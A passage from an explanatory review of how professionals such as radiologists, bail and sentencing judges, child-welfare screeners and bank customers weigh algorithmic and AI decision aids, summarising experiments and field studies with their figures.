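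| Prediction from double counting | Observed | Correct updating | Under-weighting only | Both errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps | −9.5 | −20.8 | −14.3 | −1.8 |
| Could go either way | +3.2 | −1.0 | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| AI harms | +4.2 | −8.5 | −6.0 | +2.3 |

The model with both errors predicts the right sign in every row, and neither alternative does. But it gets the sizes badly wrong, especially in the first row, where the real improvement was about five times as large as predicted.

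The evidence for double counting is stronger than the evidence that radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to themselves. The radiologists' stated probabilities averaged 23%, while the specialists found these conditions in about 15% of cases. When the researchers corrected the radiologists' own readings for such miscalibration, the weights were almost equal, at 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for themselves. The version with double counting still fitted best.

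### Could radiologists be over-weighting weak evidence?

The card experiments described earlier suggest another explanation. People in those experiments gave too much weight to weak evidence, and an uncertain output from an AI may seem like weak evidence.

But an uncertain output is not always weak evidence. If 15% of patients have a condition and the AI's probabilities are accurate, an output of 50% has a likelihood ratio of 5.7. An output of 15% sounds more decisive, but its ratio is 1, so it carries no evidence. The output's value to the radiologist depends on how much it adds to her own reading. An output of 50% may add very little if she has already noticed the same patch. In that case, over-weighting weak evidence and counting the patch twice would both make her shift her estimate too far.

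The two explanations differ when the AI's output points one way by itself and the other way in light of the radiologist's own reading. A radiologist who double counts then moves in the wrong direction, while one who merely over-weights weak evidence still moves in the right one. The harm in the last row of the table therefore favours double counting. But the researchers had to estimate the correct direction, and some apparent moves in the wrong direction may have occurred because a radiologist's first probability was too high.

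Both errors may also occur together. The model gives AI evidence the same weight whatever its strength, so it cannot show whether radiologists gave weak outputs more weight than strong ones. The researchers added squared terms to look for curvature and found little. But if radiologists over-weighted weak evidence, the line would bend one way for evidence of disease and the other way for evidence against it, and a squared term cannot capture that shape.

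In July 2026, Kovach and colleagues re-analysed the same data, grouping answers by the radiologist's first probability and the AI's probability. When the AI's probability was above 66% or below 33%, radiologists changed their own probability more if their first view was extreme and the AI contradicted it than if their first view was moderate. Kovach and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. It does not separate over-weighting from double counting, because the groups don't show how much each AI output added to the radiologist's own reading.

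Their work raises a third possibility, that radiologists simply average the AI's probability with their own. Both models that best described their face-judging participants can take this form when an AI gives an exact probability. A radiologist who starts at 5% and gives a fifth of the weight to an AI's 40% ends at 12%. Averaging would harm confident radiologists when the AI is uncertain and help when the AI's probability is rightly close to zero, much as the experiment found.

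With a 15% base rate, the model with both errors predicts about 10% in the same case, so the two are hard to tell apart. The two differ most when the first probability is extreme, but Agarwal and colleagues had to change probabilities below 5% to 5%, and those above 95% to 95%, before calculating log odds. They rejected another simple rule, that radiologists report whichever probability is higher, because radiologists also revised their estimates downwards, but report no test of averaging.

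The AI's calibration may also have contributed. In the largest design, its probabilities averaged about 31%, roughly twice the rate at which the specialists found the two main conditions. A radiologist who accepted those probabilities would often have given estimates that were too high. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether radiologists updated incorrectly or misunderstood what the AI's numbers meant.

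The data therefore suggest that over-weighting weak evidence isn't the whole explanation, though it could be part of it. A better test would compare AI outputs that are equally strong evidence on their own, some based on the X-ray the radiologist reads and others on a blood test the radiologist hasn't seen. Double counting should do harm only when the output is based on the X-ray.

### The doctor alone or the AI alone

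Whatever the cause, the observed accuracy of each arrangement can show who should decide which cases. Agarwal and colleagues assumed that a hospital runs the AI on every X-ray at no cost and then uses its probability to choose one of three routes:

- the AI decides alone
- a radiologist decides without seeing the AI's probability
- a radiologist decides with it

They set the cost of a reading at $10, with or without the AI, and varied the cost of a missed diagnosis. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should decide up to 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's probability.

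The AI's advice improved radiologists' judgement mainly in cases where radiologists were least needed. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, its output helped radiologists, but the AI alone did better still. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better than the AI, and seeing its output made them worse. Radiologists also took about 4% longer when reading with the AI.

The best division of cases reduced errors and saved about $4.90 of each $10 reading, compared with having a radiologist read every case unaided. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to radiologists assisted by the AI. Even then, the AI should decide 21% of cases alone when a missed diagnosis costs $10,000, because a radiologist would reach the same decision.

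These savings may be hard to achieve in a hospital. The calculation covers one finding at a time, but a radiologist usually checks an X-ray for many. If a radiologist has to read the X-ray for one finding, letting the AI assess another saves little. Radiologists who receive only cases that were difficult for the AI may also realize how the cases were chosen and change how they read them.

### A proposal for separate roles

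Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the experiment's authors, and the physician Eric Topol have proposed a broader separation of work. The Radiological Society of North America summarised their editorial in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025). They argue that radiologists don't know when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves, and suggest three arrangements:

- **AI first:** the AI does the opening work, such as assembling a patient's background from medical records, and the radiologist then interprets the case.
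- **Doctor first:** the radiologist makes the diagnosis, and the AI drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- **Case allocation:** the AI handles some cases, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest.

A hospital could switch between them, for example by using the AI-first arrangement for chest X-rays overnight and the doctor-first one when teaching trainees.

Only case allocation resembles what the experiment tested, and it still differs in an important way. In one example from the proposal, the AI clears normal X-rays and passes abnormal ones to a radiologist, who then knows that the AI found something and may count this as evidence in addition to the patch on the image. The experiment gives no direct support for the other two arrangements, which divide tasks within a case. Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes in working hospitals and a new way of certifying AI systems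 for clinical use.

### An older AI, past patients and brief training

The AI in the experiment was CheXpert, an image classifier from 2019 that gives probabilities without reasons. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) describes a newer system that explains its reasoning and drafts a report. With its help, expert radiologists completed reports on abnormal cases in about 2.5 minutes instead of 5.5. They mostly agreed that the AI had not biased them towards wrong conclusions, but people who count the same evidence twice would probably say that too. A written explanation could reveal that the AI is relying on a shadow the radiologist has already noticed, or it could make the shadow seem more convincing.

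The participants also knew they were reading past cases, so their mistakes could not hurt anyone or lead to a lawsuit. They were still about as accurate as the radiologists who originally read the same X-rays for Stanford, and a randomly assigned bonus for accuracy made no detectable difference, which suggests that they took the task seriously. But the experiment can't show how they would use an AI when a patient's treatment depended on the answer. A Swedish mammography trial in the next section addresses that question more directly.

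Their training consisted of written instructions, a video, questions to check their understanding and 50 example X-rays with the AI's output. About 60% had used AI tools for radiology before, but none had much time to learn how this one behaved. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists over a longer period, after a hospital system introduced a tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of its positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. This was not an experiment, so they may have learned which findings to trust, or may only have become more willing to agree.

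## Studies of decision aids in everyday professional use

The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment knew that their mistakes could not hurt a patient. Records of real decisions show what professionals do when a mistake can put someone in jail or leave a child in danger. These records also cover people who have used an aid for months or years and must answer to supervisors or voters. But they often don't show what would have happened if the professional had decided differently, which is what researchers most need to know.

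### Outcomes that nobody sees

If a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether that person would have come to court and stayed out of trouble. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem because the outcomes (the "labels") exist only for defendants the judge chose to release.

Suppose a judge decides 1,000 cases and releases 800 defendants. An algorithm would also release 800, but not exactly the same people. Misconduct means missing a court date or getting arrested for a new crime.

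| | Algorithm would release | Algorithm would detain |
|---|---|---|
| Judge released | 720 people, 90 cases of misconduct | 80 people, 30 cases of misconduct |
| Judge detained | 80 people, outcome unknown | 120 people, outcome unknown |

Of the 800 people the judge released, 120 committed misconduct, or 15%. She jailed 80 people the algorithm would have released. Depending on how many of them would have committed misconduct, the algorithm's rate would be anywhere from 11% (none) to 21% (all). The records alone therefore cannot show whether her departures from the algorithm did good or harm.

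The judge may have jailed those 80 people because she knew something that was not in the algorithm's data, such as a threat against a witness. A researcher therefore can't assume that they would have behaved like the other defendants with low scores.

If a court assigns cases more or less at random, other judges' decisions can help estimate how many jailed people would have committed misconduct if released. This judge released 90% of the 800 people the algorithm would release, and 12.5% of those she released, or 90 people, committed misconduct. Suppose a more lenient colleague releases 95% of a similar group, and 13% of those released commit misconduct. Extending this trend in a straight line to a release rate of 100% gives 13.5%, or 108 people. An estimated 18 of the 80 people the judge jailed against the algorithm's advice would therefore have committed misconduct, compared with 30 of the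 80 she released against its advice. If the trend is a straight line, she would have done better to follow the algorithm.

### Bail judges who overrule an algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, applied this method to 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. Without it, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on what they assumed about jailed defendants.

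The algorithm rated each defendant's risk from 1 to 6 and recommended release or detention. Judges could overrule it, but the law allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. Overall, they departed from its recommendations in 18% of cases. These figures count people who did not pay their bail as detained. The algorithm did influence the judges, since release rates fell by almost 14 percentage points at the point where its recommendation changed from release to detention.

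Judges may depart from the algorithm's recommendations frequently without under-weighting them. Among released defendants, misconduct was about 15 percentage points more common in the group the algorithm recommended detaining, but a judge could accept that figure and still think the risk too low to justify jail. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. This comparison does not penalize judges for leniency, so it tests how well they can tell risky defendants from safe ones.

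On average, the misconduct rate among people the judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. The 69% estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 14 percentage points.

A judge can do worse than chance at choosing whom to release. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. Angelova and colleagues estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everyone. If both figures are right, only about 9% of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct if released, so the judges jailed people who were safer on average than those they released. The 9% is uncertain, because it would rise to about 15% if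 the 14.7% were one standard error (one percentage point) higher. Releasing everyone would still have led to more misconduct in total, because more people would have been free to commit it.

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They and the other judges overruled it at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar in the data, so Angelova and colleagues attribute the difference to how judges used information the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, the stronger judges put more weight than the weaker ones on mental health, drug use and financial resources, and less on demographic factors such as race.

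These differences were fairly stable. When a judge's earlier cases predicted a misconduct rate one point above the algorithm's, the judge's rate in later cases was, on average, 0.69 points above it. But the estimates for individual judges are too noisy for a court to use in deciding which judges to trust with overrides. The study had no group of judges who worked without the algorithm, so it cannot show whether the scores improved judges' decisions.

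Public scrutiny made judges follow an algorithm's recommendations more often without making their decisions more accurate. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before a competitive partisan election. The judges returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct rates hardly changed.

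### Sentencing judges with other goals

Bail judges in that city had one legal objective, but judges who sentence convicted people may also consider punishment, rehabilitation and how much blame a person deserves. So a sentencing judge may depart from a risk score while still accepting its estimate of the risk.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied Virginia, which introduced risk scores statewide for some nonviolent felonies in 2002. Officials set a cut-off meant to identify the 25% of eligible offenders with the lowest risk, and recommended that judges give them a shorter sentence or no jail or prison time. The front page of the judge's paperwork had a tick box for this recommendation. The score was on a later page, and the paperwork did not give the probability of reoffending.

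Fewer than half of the offenders with this recommendation received the lighter punishment, but the recommendation still had an effect. Offenders just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter, although the two groups had almost the same risk. Judges were therefore responding to the recommendation as well as to the risk. This was not necessarily an error, because the recommendation brought a lighter sentence within the state's guidelines, and judges had to justify any departure from the guidelines in writing. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, reports a similar effect on bail in Kentucky, where adding recommendations to an algorithm's predictions changed judges' decisions even when the predictions stayed the same.

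Many of the Virginia judges' departures favoured young offenders. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, but courts have long treated it as a reason for leniency. After Virginia introduced the scores, young offenders' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders'. If judges had always followed the recommendations, it would have risen by 15. The judges may have understood the risk but cared more about blame. In that case, a researcher who compared sentences only with risk would wrongly conclude that they under-weighted age.

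Other departures from the scores are harder to defend. In the courts that responded most to them, judges were more lenient towards white offenders with high scores than towards black offenders with the same scores.

Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the scores reduced reoffending, and judges seemed to use them less over time. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that the scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration, and that the pattern of departures from the scores suggests the judges had other objectives. The scores may also have been of little use, because even under ideal conditions, predictions explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending.

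### Child-welfare workers and faulty scores

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created a rare test of whether professionals respond to the quality of a decision aid. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, they saw a risk score from 1 to 20, based on government records about the family. The system labelled a call a "mandatory" investigation if the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, and a worker then needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss it.

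The county later discovered that the system had miscalculated some scores, often because it read entries in the records as zero. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* and compared them with those the workers had seen.

| Calls | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All calls labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Calls wrongly labelled mandatory | 57% |
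| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, all others | about 30% |

Workers used the scores. Before the county introduced them, workers investigated 58% of the calls that would have qualified as mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71%. But they did not always follow the scores. They investigated calls that should have had the mandatory label about equally often whatever score they saw, even if it was more than 12 points too low. They were less successful with scores that were too high. Outside the highest band, they investigated calls with these scores about as often as calls with correct scores.

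Workers could have produced this pattern without realising that any score was wrong, because they had access to the correct records and knew what the caller had said. Suppose two calls have the same score, which suggests a 30% chance that the family needs help, but one score leaves out a family history with a likelihood ratio of 4. A worker who trusts both scores equally and then takes the history into account will put the chance for that call at 63%. Always adding the history would correct the faulty scores, but it would double count the history when a correct score already included it, which is the error radiologists made in the chest X-ray experiment.

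The study is good evidence that workers kept using their own information, but weaker evidence that they could recognise a bad score. The outcomes were consistent with the workers' decisions. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, more than half of those whose score was too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others. But the selective-labels problem applies again, because nobody knows how many of the families whose calls were dismissed needed help. Some of the recalculated scores may also reflect information that emerged after the call.

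De-Arteaga and colleagues note that these workers had learned the job before the scores existed. Staff who have always had a score may be less practised at reading the records and may miss more of the score's errors.

### Breast screening in Sweden

A randomised trial can show whether a decision aid improves results in everyday practice. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI support or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram.

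| | With AI support | Standard procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The trial reduces the selective-labels problem, because many cancers that radiologists miss come to light later. Gommers and colleagues counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed before a woman's next screening or within two years of her last one. There were 12% fewer with AI support, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. This met the trial's main aim of showing that AI support was not substantially worse.

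For the women, AI support made the screening result slightly stronger evidence. Based on the figures in the table, a positive result had a likelihood ratio of about 54 with AI support and 49 without. A negative result was also more reassuring with AI support, because its likelihood ratio was about 0.20 rather than 0.27.

The AI's risk score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. One read those with low or intermediate risk and two read those with high risk, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% went to a single reader, which cut the reading workload by 44%. The AI also helped radiologists find cancers. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* describes an earlier version of the software, which gave each examination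 a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images.

Sending most mammograms to one reader instead of the standard two saves work, but it probably does not explain why radiologists found more cancers. The marks may have drawn attention to cancers that radiologists would otherwise have missed. Radiologists may also have looked harder at high-risk mammograms, or had more time for each one.

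None of this shows whether radiologists gave strong AI findings more weight than weak ones. Suppose radiologists would find 74 of 100 cancers unaided, and the AI puts a strong mark on 7 of the rest and a weak mark on 14. Radiologists who act on every strong mark and ignore every weak one will find 81 cancers, but radiologists who act on a third of the marks at random will also find 81. The second group would probably raise more false alarms, but false alarms also depend on how cautious radiologists are for other reasons. To tell the two groups apart, researchers would need each radiologist's judgement before and after seeing marks of different strengths.

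Screening programmes elsewhere have reported similar gains, though without random assignment. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings in Denmark. In a German study of 463,094 women, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. These figures also do not show how radiologists weighed the AI's output.

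### Investment advice at a German bank

Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, ran a field experiment that varied who appeared to be giving the advice. In late 2021, they recruited customers at two branches of a German savings bank. For each of ten personal loans, customers were given €100 and decided whether to invest it. The loans had already ended, so the researchers knew which borrowers had defaulted. At least one in ten customers would receive the actual payout from one of their decisions.

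The researchers first had 27 of the bank's advisers assess loans on their own and then with an AI's risk ratings. The advisers' final recommendations differed from the AI's 30% of the time but were about as accurate as the AI's. For the ten loans that customers saw, the AI and the advisers working with it were each right about seven of them.

The 130 customers made their own decisions, received advice and decided again. On the four loans where the two sources gave identical advice, customers' final decisions matched it 79% of the time when they believed it came from a banker working with AI, and 68% of the time when they believed it came from AI alone. Across all ten loans, after adjusting for differences in the advice and the customers, the gap was 15.5 percentage points.

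Customers therefore gave more weight to advice that was no more accurate. Two findings count against the explanation that they expected a banker to catch the AI's mistakes, though that would have been a reasonable expectation. A third group received the bankers' advice without learning that AI was involved, and followed it about as often. Yang and colleagues then ran an online experiment in which everyone learned that the advice was right about 70% of the time, and concluded that a banker's involvement worked mainly by increasing emotional trust.

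The extra trust led to better results, especially on risky loans, because most of the advice was good. The experiment shows that a banker's name makes people more willing to follow advice in general, but did not test whether they follow good advice more than bad.

In a more recent experiment, reported in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 400 members of South Korean workplace pension plans either an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation for dividing a hypothetical balance between 11 products. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into people's final choices, close to the average weight of advice in laboratory studies. Responses varied, as they did in those studies. About a fifth of participants changed nothing, while those who revised their choices typically made about half of the suggested change. Adding a short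 rationale made no detectable difference. The two recommendations led to portfolios with about the same return for the risk taken, so the experiment could not test whether people would follow better advice more closely.
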